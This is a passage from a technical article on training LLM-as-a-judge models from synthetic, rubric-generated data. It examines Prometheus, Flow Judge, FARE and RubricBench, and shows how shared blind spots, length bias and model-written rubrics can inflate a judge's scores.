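# Training judge models on synthetic evaluation data made from rubrics, and the blind spots that generator and grader can share

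## Judge models, rubrics and machine-made training examples

A judge model is a language model that grades the output of another AI system. A developer gives it a question, an assistant's answer and a written rubric, and the judge returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of reasons. The rubric sets out a criterion, such as "the answer states only what the source supports", and describes what earns each score. Researchers call this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

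The use of judge models has spread because the other ways of grading free text have limits. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but a program that looks for an expected phrase will reject a correct answer that is worded differently. People remain the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. Models can grade open-ended text at scale, though they may give different verdicts on the same answer and need calibrating against human graders.

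Many judges are general-purpose models with a grading prompt. Others are trained further on thousands of graded examples, and very often other models wrote the questions, documents, answers and grades in those examples. This saves a lot of money, but related models may then write the test, take it and grade it, in which case a high score is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Three grading formats

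*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the technical report on a judge with 8 billion parameters, covers the three common evaluation formats. In classification, the judge reads one answer and returns a label such as pass or fail. In absolute scoring, it reads one answer and returns a number, typically from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers shuffle the order of the pair because judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position.

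Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers, but a company checking its own product seldom has two answers to compare. In more than 100 user interviews, Atla's team found that users preferred absolute scores, which can show whether a problem such as an invented detail is absent, slight or severe. Two absolute scores can also be converted into a pairwise preference. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to score two answers from 0 to 10. From those scores, A and B, they compute the probability that the second answer is better as 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(B − A))). Equal scores give 0.5, and scores of 6 and 8 give about 0.65.

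A model that judges well in one format may not judge well in another. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models that had no special training as judges. Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked first at marking solutions right or wrong, with 89.55% of verdicts correct, though the judges were given the correct answers. It ranked ninth at scoring whole conversations from 1 to 5.

### One complete example

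Suppose an online clothes shop runs an assistant that uses the shop's returns policy to answer customers' questions. A search step fetches the relevant passage, called the retrieved context, and the assistant writes a reply from it. A judge then checks the reply for faithfulness, which means that it says only what the retrieved context supports. One training example for such a judge might look like this.

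| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Query | My coat arrived 40 days ago and I haven't worn it. Can I get my money back? |
| Retrieved context | Unworn items with tags: full refund up to 30 days after delivery, store credit from day 31 to day 60. Sale items: exchange only. |
| Answer | Yes, you are still inside our 60-day returns period. Send the coat back unworn, with its tags on, and we will refund your card within five working days. |
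| Criterion | Does the answer state only what the policy supports? |
| Score descriptions | 5: the policy supports every statement. 4: the main point has support, one minor detail does not. 3: the main point has support, several details do not. 2: the main point lacks support or contradicts the policy, but other statements have support. 1: no statement has support. |
| Critique | At day 40 the policy offers store credit, so the promise of a refund contradicts it. The policy gives no time limit of five working days. The 60-day period and the condition about tags are correct. |
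| Score | 2 |

The judge receives everything down to the score descriptions and learns to write the critique before the score. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), an early open judge, also received a reference answer that would earn a 5. Flow AI's *Flow Judge*, a later and smaller judge, did not, since a company rarely has a perfect reply to a question that a customer has just asked.

Anthropic's guide contains a similar case, a refund for a frustrated customer. Under one line of its rubric, a model checks that the reply is based on the policy the assistant fetched, since this requires reading the reply. Ordinary code checks the database to confirm that the refund went through.

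### Why developers train small judges

Cost was the most prominent complaint in 2023. Kim and colleagues put the cost at over $2,000 for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to grade four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items. Prices have since fallen substantially, and the prompted judges that Lushtaku and colleagues compared in August 2026 cost between $0.25 and $4.16 per 1,000 judgments. But a company that monitors every conversation must pay to judge each one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a strong judge cost eight times as much per call as a cheap one. In one file-conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), the judging cost more than twice as much as the conversion itself.

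Privacy is another reason to use a small judge model. A judge on an outside company's servers receives whatever the customer typed, which rules it out for some regulated businesses. A small model can run on a single graphics card in the business's own building.

The provider of a hosted model can update it without notice or retire it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the default judge for several public benchmarks. Li points out that if the judge can be updated silently, a monitoring team that sees its average score fall cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three judges score the same research proposals and compared which ones landed in the top 30%. Between 37% and 59% of that selection changed. One new version, of the Mistral-Small model, gave 93% of the proposals the same score while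 still writing comments specific to each. All of these models had downloadable weights, so a user could have kept the old version, but users of a hosted judge may not have that option.

Fixing a judge model's weights doesn't make it fully reliable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two fixed versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet changed about 5% and 15% of their verdicts when rerun. A frozen judge can also come to agree less with people because the conversations it grades have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift.

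These arguments support using a small judge under one's own control, but recent evidence on whether that judge needs training is mixed. In Lushtaku and colleagues' comparison, a prompted open model with 31 billion parameters agreed with people better than a specially trained judge with 70 billion, at about a third of the cost. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that prompted commercial models clearly beat the Prometheus judges, which they attributed mainly to the older, weaker models those judges were built on. However, Atla's judge matched expert labels more often than the model it started from, with 72% against 66% on financial questions and 74% against 64% on medical dialogues. Training can therefore improve a small model, but it does not reliably make that model better than a newer one with a good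 prompt.

### Why machines write the examples

A training set needs graded answers, and human grades are slow to collect. Dev and colleagues paid office assistants $60 an hour to grade school essays. Each assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays, at a cost of about $300. GPT-4.1 graded the same essays in ten seconds for 19 cents, and its grades were closer to the experts' than the assistants' were. The human labels worth collecting are therefore mostly those from experts, which are even scarcer. One of the biology tests in the RAND report has only 48 answers, each graded by three people with doctorates.

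Grading against individual rubrics adds work because borderline cases need discussion. For *RubricEval* (2026), two people labelled 506 items independently and discussed their disagreements, and an automated method had to cover the rest of the benchmark. Having people grade the 100,000 answers in the Prometheus training set would have cost about $640,000 at the essay graders' rate of roughly $6.40 each. The gap between human and machine costs is as wide for images. *RubiCap* (2026) puts human descriptions at $5 to $10 apiece, compared with 1.3 cents for machine-written descriptions and the rubrics to grade them.

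Bad answers are also scarce because a working assistant gets most questions right. Its logs consist largely of replies that deserve a 4 or a 5, and a judge trained on them could do well by returning a 5 every time. Asking a strong model for more answers doesn't help much, because it will normally try to write good ones. Without other instructions, it would have offered store credit to the customer with the coat. Developers therefore give the model a target score, such as 2, and ask for a reply that deserves it. Kim and colleagues collected equal numbers of answers at each of the five scores so that the judge would not learn to favour any of them.

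### Four roles, sometimes one family

This process has four roles. The generator writes the customer's query, the policy and the flawed reply. The labeller, a model or a person, writes the critique and score used as the training target. The judge learns from those labels. The model being judged is the shop's assistant, whose replies the judge will grade after training.

One model family, meaning models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or ancestor, can do several of these jobs. GPT-4 generated and labelled the training examples for Prometheus, and also provided one of the standards used to test it. For Flow Judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples and then labelled them together with GPT-4o. In the RAND work, GPT-4.1 wrote synthetic answers meant to earn a target score, and o4-mini, also from OpenAI, graded them. The researchers kept an answer only if its grade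 matched the target. Dev and colleagues warn that relying on such agreement "may mask subtle biases or failure modes".

The overlap can also occur in the test. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro checked the synthetic items that were then used to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with three other judges. *Beyond Leaderboards* acknowledges that the judge in its chatbot test belongs to the same family as one of the models being compared. A shared model family is only a reason for suspicion until someone measures its effect. Some developers avoid the overlap, as in *CASTLE* (2026), a paper on training a search system, which takes its training and evaluation labels from separate sources. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for people who use judges, asks them at least to record the judge's family and version.

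### How to measure agreement

Every test of a judge compares its verdicts with reference labels. Suppose 20 of 100 replies from the shop's assistant make a claim that the policy does not support. The judge flags 25 replies, and 15 of those are faulty.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 15 correct flags and 70 correct passes, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 60%.
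- Recall is the share of faulty replies that the judge flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which here comes to 0.67 and is low whenever either of them is low.
- Correlation, for numerical scores, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, Spearman's only their rank order.

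Each of these measures can make a poor judge look good. In the example, a judge that passed every reply would have 80% accuracy but catch no bad replies. A judge that marked every answer one point too high would have a perfect correlation. Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. The judge in the example scores 0.57, but real values can be far lower. In Lushtaku and colleagues' comparison, the best judges reached 0.17 when tested against users' choices between strong chatbots. The researchers themselves reached only 0.2 when they relabelled 200 items by hand, so a low kappa sometimes reflects a question on which people also disagree.

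None of these formulas depends on where the reference labels came from. If a model wrote them, the result is agreement with that model.

### Three failures that look alike

Under the policy in the example, sale items qualify for exchange only, but the critique omits this clause. The customer did not say whether the coat was a sale item, and the assistant did not ask. Suppose another reply correctly offers store credit at day 40 but also leaves out the sale clause. The policy supports every statement in that reply, but a customer who bought the coat on sale would wrongly believe they could get store credit.

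An untested error is one that no test example contains, so a judge can miss it without lowering its accuracy, recall or other test scores. The generator may produce hundreds of replies with wrong deadlines and invented fees but none that misleads by omission. The rubric can cause the same gap, since a criterion about unsupported statements does not cover missing ones. Chehbouni and colleagues include the question "What do the criteria miss?" in their checklist. It matters more for model-written rubrics, which *RubricBench* (2026) found less useful to judges than human-written ones.

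A shared miss is an error that appears in the tests but that both the labeller and the judge overlook. Suppose the rubric does require every relevant condition, and one test reply omits the sale clause. If the labeller and the judge both give it a 5, the test counts as a success and the mistake raises the reported score. A person who knows the policy could correct the label, and so might a model from another family, if it doesn't overlook the same omission. Relabelling can't fix an untested error because there is no item to relabel. Shared misses and untested errors both come from blind spots, which are kinds of error that a model regularly fails to produce when writing tests or to notice when grading.

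The remaining failure is a preference for familiar style, which can occur without any factual mistake. Suppose two replies give a customer the same correct information, one in a plain sentence and the other with a warm opening and tidy steps. The judge scores the second higher because it resembles text from the judge's own model family. One case of this is preference leakage, where a model trained on text from a model related to the judge gets inflated scores. The preference mainly distorts comparisons. A shop choosing between two assistants may pick the one that writes like the judge, even if the judge catches every wrong deadline in both. Detecting the preference requires pairs of answers that differ in style but are equal in substance, which a test made only of right and wrong answers does not contain.

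## How a training set is built from seed rubrics

Building a training set starts with rubrics, because the set will include a reply that omits the shop's rule on sale items only if some rubric prompts the generator to write one. Developers write or check a few rubrics themselves, and these are called seed rubrics. Language models then generate more rubrics from the seeds, write requests to fit them, and answer those requests both well and badly. Kim and colleagues developed this process for Prometheus in 2023, and Flow AI adapted it in 2024 for products like the shop's assistant. Both described their work in enough detail to follow step by step, and later projects still use their methods and sometimes their data.

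### Prometheus: from 50 rubrics to 100,000 examples

To train Prometheus, Kim and colleagues each wrote rubrics on whatever they considered most important in a model's answers, which gave them 50 seeds. They then showed GPT-4 four random seeds and told it to brainstorm a new criterion that people in various industries might find practical, with a description for each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics so that the judge would learn to apply a criterion even when it was worded differently. Ten rounds of this produced 1,000 rubrics.

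GPT-4 then wrote 20 user requests for each rubric. Each request had to make the criterion relevant without revealing it; a maths problem, for example, would not test formality. In the same call, GPT-4 wrote the reference answer, a reply that would earn a 5. The prompt specified a detailed reply, unless the rubric was about brevity, and one that looked like normal output from a well-prompted GPT-4. The reference answer in every example therefore has GPT-4's style by design, and a judge trained on these examples could learn to reward that style along with quality.

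In the last step, GPT-4 received the request, the rubric, the reference answer and a target score, and wrote a reply that deserved that score and a critique explaining why. With 1,000 rubrics, 20 requests per rubric and five scores per request, this made 100,000 examples. When the target was 5, GPT-4 had to write a top-scoring answer different from the reference, so that the judge would not be comparing two copies of the same text.

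GPT-4 was given a target score before it wrote the reply, and the critique had to end with a sentence stating that target as the overall score. If GPT-4 was asked for a reply worth a 2 but wrote one worth a 3, the critique still had to justify a 2, and Prometheus was trained on that critique.

The researchers first tried to generate everything in one call, but the replies and critiques for different scores came out too similar. Using one call for the request and its reference answer and another for the reply and its critique worked better and cost less. They measured variety by the share of distinct word pairs, which was 0.60 for the rubrics, 0.43 for the requests, 0.32 for the replies and 0.26 for the critiques. Some of that decline is expected because larger bodies of text repeat themselves more, and all 100,000 critiques had to share a closing phrase. Still, the training set is less varied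 than its count of 100,000 examples suggests.

### Flow Judge: from 31 criteria to 5,102 examples

In the Prometheus data, an example has one instruction and one answer to grade. Flow AI wanted examples closer to real products, where the system may also receive retrieved documents or a company's guidelines. Its annotators started with 31 criteria, which the company calls "metrics". Each was a single line about one aspect of quality, such as faithfulness, tone or grammar, and applied to any industry. Every metric got three rubrics, one each for pass/fail, 3-point and 5-point scoring. Strong models helped draft the rubrics, and people reviewed all 93.

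The seeds determine which faults the dataset is likely to contain. Flow AI's list has one metric for faithfulness and another for "context utilization", which measures whether the answer uses the retrieved documents enough. Including context utilization can lead the generator to write bad replies that omit the sale clause.

| Step | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the seeds | People, helped by strong models | 31 metrics × 3 scales = 93 rubrics |
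| Adapt them to 14 industries | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,302 rubrics |
| Rewrite each one | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for complexity, Llama 3.1 70B for wording | 1,302 more, 2,604 in all |
| Write inputs and answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7,531 examples |
| Label, filter and balance | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the labels | 5,102 examples |

Adapting a rubric means restating a general criterion for a particular setting. In e-commerce, faithfulness might mean that a reply matches the returns policy, and in law, that a contract summary adds no new terms. The 14 settings also included healthcare, finance, manufacturing and logistics.

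Human reviewers found the adapted rubrics simpler than the ones companies use in practice. Flow AI therefore had models rewrite all of them, making half more complex and rewording the other half. In the complexity rewrites, GPT-4o or Claude could rename the metric and add 20 to 30 words of detail to the descriptions, but could not change the scale or introduce new inputs. Llama only paraphrased, which Flow AI thought needed less reasoning. Flow AI kept the originals in the dataset alongside the rewrites.

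This expansion produced 28 times as many rubrics from the same 31 ideas. The Prometheus process gave GPT-4 more freedom, so it could generate criteria that nobody on the team had thought of. The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, since Flow AI's rubrics cannot go far beyond what its annotators listed, while most of the Prometheus rubrics reflect the criteria GPT-4 tends to generate.

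Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote examples from the rubrics, each with its inputs and an answer meant to earn a target score. One example for every score on every rubric would have made 8,680, about 15% more than the 7,531 that Flow AI reports, and Flow AI does not explain the difference. GPT-4o and Claude then graded every answer, and their grades replaced the target scores, so an answer that had missed its target could still get the right label. Flow AI combined the two grades, discarded examples on which they were completely opposed, and removed some examples with the most common scores to make the distribution more even, which left about two-thirds of Claude's examples.

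Flow AI's model card for the judge, *Flow-Judge-v0.1*, includes a sample input. In it, a customer received a green T-shirt instead of a blue one and a phone case that does not fit, and paid for express shipping that took over a week. The reply promises an exchange and two refunds, then adds 20% off the next order. The criterion is how well the reply addresses the customer's issues. The input includes no shop policy, so a judge could give this reply a 5 even if the shop has never offered such a discount.

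### Why the split comes before the expansion

Developers hold back part of a dataset to test the judge on examples it has not trained on. Flow AI split the seeds before adapting or rewriting any of them, using 75% for training, 10% for validation (choosing between versions of the judge) and 15% for the final test.

The timing of the split matters because 28 rubrics derive from each seed, two for each industry. If the company had shuffled all 2,604 rubrics and then held back 15%, a typical test rubric would have had about 20 rubrics from the same seed in the training set. The judge would have been trained on faithfulness in law and finance, then tested on faithfulness in healthcare. Its score would have been a poor measure of how it handles a new criterion, which is what a company with its own rubric needs to know.

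Removing related examples afterwards is much harder than keeping them apart from the start. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of benchmark problems, then ran the standard filters on the duplicates they found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, because most filters look for matching strings of text.

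The check on Prometheus's test rubrics has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 50 rubrics that they considered unseen, citing low overlap with the training rubrics on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Rubrics that a model has deliberately paraphrased would also be expected to have low overlap, so the same criterion could still appear in both the training and test sets. The paper also describes the 50 rubrics as hand-crafted in one passage and as generated in the same way as the training set in another. Prometheus agreed with GPT-4 almost equally well on seen and unseen rubrics, which may mean that it can apply new criteria or that the unseen rubrics contained few of them.

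Flow AI's early split avoids this problem but leaves another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in both the training and the test set, and the same two models labelled both. If the bad answers Claude writes tend to fail in the same few ways, a judge that has learned to spot those failures will do well on the test, but that skill may be of little use in practice.

An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues suggests how large such an effect can be. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which it had not been trained on in any form. A related benchmark showed no gain, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so it was a poor comparison. The experiment also tested problem solving, and the effect may be different for grading.

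*RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a judge whose training excluded every criterion and score description in the test set. The judge chose the right score 75.4% of the time on this test, against 57.1% for Jev, a commercial competitor. But Jev was ahead on six of eight sets of answers with human labels. The researchers describe their own test as measuring "new criteria of a familiar kind".

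Flow AI's seeds also overlap. The list has one metric for following instructions and another for following instructions with context, as well as separate metrics for tone and style. If one of a pair went into training and the other into the test, the test rubric was only partly new. The test has 890 examples, but they cover only about five metrics (15% of 31).

### Longer answers with higher scores

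Before labelling its examples, Flow AI compared the answers' lengths with their scores and found that higher-scoring answers tended to be longer on all three scales. The company took this as a sign that models rate longer answers more highly. But the order of the steps suggests that GPT-4o and Claude had not graded anything yet, so these were presumably the target scores. If so, the pattern came from the generator, which wrote shorter answers when prompted for poor ones. Either way, a judge trained on the examples could have learned to treat length as a sign of quality.

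The repair made the weaker answers longer. For example, if answers that scored 5 had a median length of 120 words and answers that scored 2 had a median of 90, a model would add 30 words to each answer that scored 2 while keeping its content and style. The actual differences were usually between 20 and 40 words, which the company considered too few to change an answer's quality much.

Padding only the answers below the top score removes the simplest shortcut, counting words, but a judge could learn to recognise the padding instead. Padding also makes an answer worse on conciseness, one of the 31 metrics. Flow AI's labellers graded the answers after padding, so they could mark them down for it.

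To control length, Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to write each answer with the same number of sentences as the reference answer, whatever the target score. Models often miss such targets. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for summaries a tenth as long as the original articles. The best model came within 10% of the required length 60% of the time, and the worst only 7%. The researchers had to use a program that counted the words and sent each draft back until it fitted. For both Prometheus and Flow Judge, the developers' later plots of answer lengths are therefore better evidence. Kim and colleagues' plot shows most answers at around 200 tokens (word fragments) at every score.

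The effect of length on today's judges varies with the judge and the test. In Zarei and colleagues' comparison, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner, and 57% once the lengths were nearly equal. Some of the 74% may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length bias from a preference for fuller content by comparing answers with padded versions of themselves, and complete answers with shortened ones. A Llama judge strongly favoured padding while a Claude judge slightly penalised it, and both nearly always preferred the complete answer to the shortened one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no length bias in 21 judges on a set of chatbot questions, but warns against assuming the same for other rubrics and tasks.

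The repair is still necessary despite these results, because a small judge can learn whatever predicts the score in its training examples. If the poor answers are short because the generator wrote them that way, the judge will learn that short answers are poor, even if every label is fair.

### Checking 100 items after each step

People at Flow AI reviewed 100 random items after every step. They began with a small batch and fixed the problems they found before generating the full set. They went through several versions of the prompt for writing examples this way.

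A sample of 100 items will usually include common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 3% of the items in the dataset have a particular fault, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If one item in 200 has the fault, the chance is 39%. Flow AI does not report how many faults its reviewers found, so the error rate of the finished dataset is unknown.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do give such figures for a more recent dataset, PointRubric, in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They started with 3,000 questions and rewrote the rubric for each as six criteria. In a sample of 50 rewrites, 47 kept the main intent of the original. After filtering, 1,042 questions remained, each with four answers labelled by GPT-4o. The researchers graded 100 of the answers themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted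 by importance. Most of the disagreements were about softer qualities, including completeness, which a reply lacks when it omits the sale clause.

Reviewing a dataset's items is also a poor way to find out what it lacks. Flow AI acknowledges that its training set has no long documents or structured formats such as JSON, because these are harder to generate. The judge later did badly on a test with JSON inputs, so a blind spot can start with data that is hard to generate.

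### Larger datasets from more sources

The early datasets and judges are still in use. Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained their judge on 34,261 examples, 22,450 of them from Prometheus, so text that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 was still shaping a new judge in October 2026. *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns documents into training questions and answers, kept only those that Flow Judge graded 4 or 5. Any fault that Flow Judge regularly overlooks could therefore pass into the training data of other models.

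Newer datasets can be far larger. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FARE, a pair of judges that the software company Salesforce trained on 2.5 million samples, 25 times as many as Prometheus had and almost 500 times as many as Flow AI had. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets labeled by people or strong models. In these datasets, the comparisons between two answers were mostly about chat, and few tasks required a judge to decide whether an answer was correct. The datasets also lacked questions from the newest and hardest reasoning datasets.

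The researchers filled these gaps with about 1.1 million synthetic samples. For tool use, a program inserted a mistake into a correct instruction to a piece of software, such as an extra argument or the wrong type of value. For maths and logic, 12 models from six families wrote up to 20 answers per question, and the researchers sorted the answers by comparing them with the known solution. No model had to aim for a target score, and using a variety of generators makes the judge less likely to learn only one model's mistakes.

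But this approach needs questions with checkable answers. The shop has no answer key for a message about a coat, which may have many good replies. Only three of FARE's 24 sources supply scores for single answers, the format that users preferred in Atla's interviews. In the rest, the judge compares two answers, finds a faulty step or decides whether an answer is correct.

A larger dataset can still contain leaked test items. Xu and colleagues removed test items from their training data by matching word sequences, but this type of filter missed nearly all the reworded duplicates in the Olmo 3 study. One of FARE's data sources, When2Call, supplied both training pairs and a separate set of test questions on using software tools. The smaller FARE judge scored 80% on that test, compared with 76% for GPT-5, but only 56% on JudgeBench, a general reasoning test where GPT-5 scored 85%. The shared source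 may explain part of this difference, and so may the large amount of other tool-use data in FARE's training set.

FARE has many more answers than Prometheus but probably far fewer criteria. Xu and colleagues wrote the rubrics by hand for each source dataset, following the original annotator instructions where these existed. That suggests a few dozen rubrics for 2.5 million samples, whereas Prometheus had 1,000 for 100,000. A judge trained like FARE is trained more on spotting errors in reasoning and less on applying a rubric a customer has just written.

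Other teams have focused on producing more rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives them from pairs of answers rather than from a list of seeds. A model is given one preferred and one rejected answer and works out which rules and qualities separate them. *RubricHub* (2026) combines general principles, sample answers and the output of several models, then makes the criteria harder in a step that resembles Flow AI's complexity rewrites. The result is about 110,000 rubrics. Flow AI reviewed its 93 seeds one by one, but a small team could not review this many that way.

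## Rubrics written by models compared with rubrics written by people

When models write the rubrics, an omission affects every later step, because the generator and the labeller both work from the listed criteria.

### A rubric without the sale clause

Suppose the clothes shop asks a model to write a rubric for its returns assistant. The model lists five criteria: the reply gives the right deadline, offers the right remedy, adds nothing the policy does not support, answers the question and is polite. All five are sensible, but none requires the reply to mention conditions that could change the outcome, such as the rule that sale items can only be exchanged, not refunded.

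For low target scores, the generator writes replies with wrong deadlines, invented fees and a rude tone. For a target score of 5, it may write that the customer can get store credit until day 60 if the tags are still on. The labeller finds no violation and confirms the 5. The training data then includes the omission as part of a good answer, so the judge learns to reward it.

The test will not reveal the problem. If the shop holds back 200 of these examples and the judge scores 190 correctly, the judge is 95% accurate, but only on the five criteria. A person who relabelled the examples with the same rubric would also give the misleading reply a 5. Expanding the rubric, as developers do with seed rubrics, mostly produces new versions of the same five ideas. If one coat in five is a sale item and the assistant never mentions the clause, a fifth of the customers who ask between day 31 and day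 60 get a false promise of store credit, and the judge passes every one of those replies.

### One judge, three conditions

*RubricBench* measures the effect of the rubric by keeping the judge the same and changing only the criteria. It has 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a known human preference. The judge picks the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, or with a human rubric of two to ten yes/no checks. Two annotators drafted each human rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. The annotators saw only the request, so they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred answer.

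The table shows how often each judge chose the answer that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
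| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judge models did 22 to 28 percentage points better with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Even GPT-4o mini with a human-written rubric did better than Gemini 3 Pro with its own.

The scores without human help are low partly because the researchers chose difficult pairs. In many, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, and in others judge models had reasoned badly. The gap may be smaller on everyday requests, but a model's own rubric can make its judgments worse there. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three more general benchmarks. It averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a similar result on JudgeBench, where simple model-written rubrics lowered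 GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

RubricBench also compared automatically generated criteria with human ones. Five automated methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method generated matched no human criterion. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from general criteria chosen by people. The researchers think this probably explains its lead, which supports the use of human-written seeds.

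In one of their cases, which closely resembles the coat example, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will come to over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks only the arithmetic, so the judge prefers an answer that assumes 3%. The largest differences were on safety questions, where human rubrics state when to refuse. With one prompting method, Gemini 3 Flash got 25% of these pairs right using its own rubrics and 91% using human ones.

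Even with a good rubric, judges sometimes noted that an answer failed a required check, then chose it anyway because it explained things better.

### Why more attempts do not fill the gap

In RubricBench, having a model write more rubrics and combining them did not improve accuracy. Going from 4 sampled rubrics to 32 lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics did not help either. With two randomly chosen human criteria, however, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

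Repeated attempts may produce the same criteria, or they may produce the missing criterion but a later step discards it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) separate these two failures in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, which looks at legal due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a deal. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the documents in several ways, such as going through the contracts provision by provision or following one name across all the files. On four test tasks, the resulting pool of criteria covered an average of 87.6% of those in the experts' rubrics. Each new search method added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more criteria with the existing methods added at most 1.5.

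Most of that coverage disappeared when the researchers cut the pool to a usable length. The 60 top-ranked criteria covered only 34.9% of the experts' list, although a better choice of 60 could have covered everything the pool did. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so a rare but important requirement could rank low. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol also did the matching between criteria, and nobody checked the results by hand.

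For the shop, this suggests having the model write a criterion for each clause of the policy instead of asking it for 32 general rubrics. The sale clause would then probably get its own criterion, but the shop could still lose that criterion if it kept only the most frequent ones.

### How reliably models apply their own criteria

A complete rubric is of little use if the judge applies it differently each time. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested for this with a method called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four kinds of text and scored answers against them twice, once with scored samples in the prompt and once without. A model's two sets of scores agreed 63% to 86% of the time on the two conversational datasets, and 41% to 92% of the time on summaries of biomedical papers, where GPT-4o mini had the lowest agreement.

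The researchers also had the models apply rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama. They measured agreement between models with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all scores match and near 0 when they have little in common. It was between 0.40 and 0.81 for criteria on chat replies, but between −0.02 and 0.19 for criteria on biomedical summaries. A rubric from one model family may therefore mean something different to a labeller or judge from another, at least in a specialist field. The models also did poorly on the biomedical summaries with rubrics written by people. Their scores' correlation with human scores was never above 0.30, compared with about 0.8 for chat. The models may lack the biomedical knowledge to apply any rubric well.

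Siro and colleagues found that most of the models' criteria matched one written by people, a more favourable result than RubricBench's. But the human criteria in their datasets are broad qualities such as coherence and fluency, which are easy to match. Their measure also does not count the human criteria that a model left out. A judge could apply the shop's five criteria consistently and still give the misleading reply a 5 every time.

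### Learning criteria from known preferences

If an experienced employee has already preferred a reply that mentions the sale clause to one that does not, a model can compare the two and work out the missing criterion. OpenRubrics derives its criteria from such pairs. Liu and colleagues then have the same model judge each pair with the new rubric, and they discard the rubric if the model does not choose the preferred answer. This removes some bad rubrics, but a useless one can pass if the model would have chosen the preferred answer without it.

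Liu and colleagues used the remaining rubrics to train two models with 8 billion parameters, one to write rubrics and one to judge with them. Together they averaged 70.1% across the tests, compared with 57.7% for the untrained model doing both jobs and 61.7% for the best existing judge of similar size. Better rubrics account for only part of the gain, because the training also changed the judge. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) later found in *Rubrics on Trial* that rubrics from the trained writer gave lower accuracy (67.0%) than rubrics from a newer general-purpose model with a simple prompt (71.1%).

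Only some of the preferences behind OpenRubrics come from people. For instruction-following tasks, programs checked whether each answer met the requirements. For science and medicine, two reward models (models trained to score answers) ranked the answers. If a reward model does not penalise an omission, comparing the answers it ranks highest and lowest is unlikely to reveal the missing criterion.

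Sun and colleagues also derive criteria from comparisons but concentrate on the hardest pairs. They took the idea from support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends on the examples closest to it. Their procedure has five steps:

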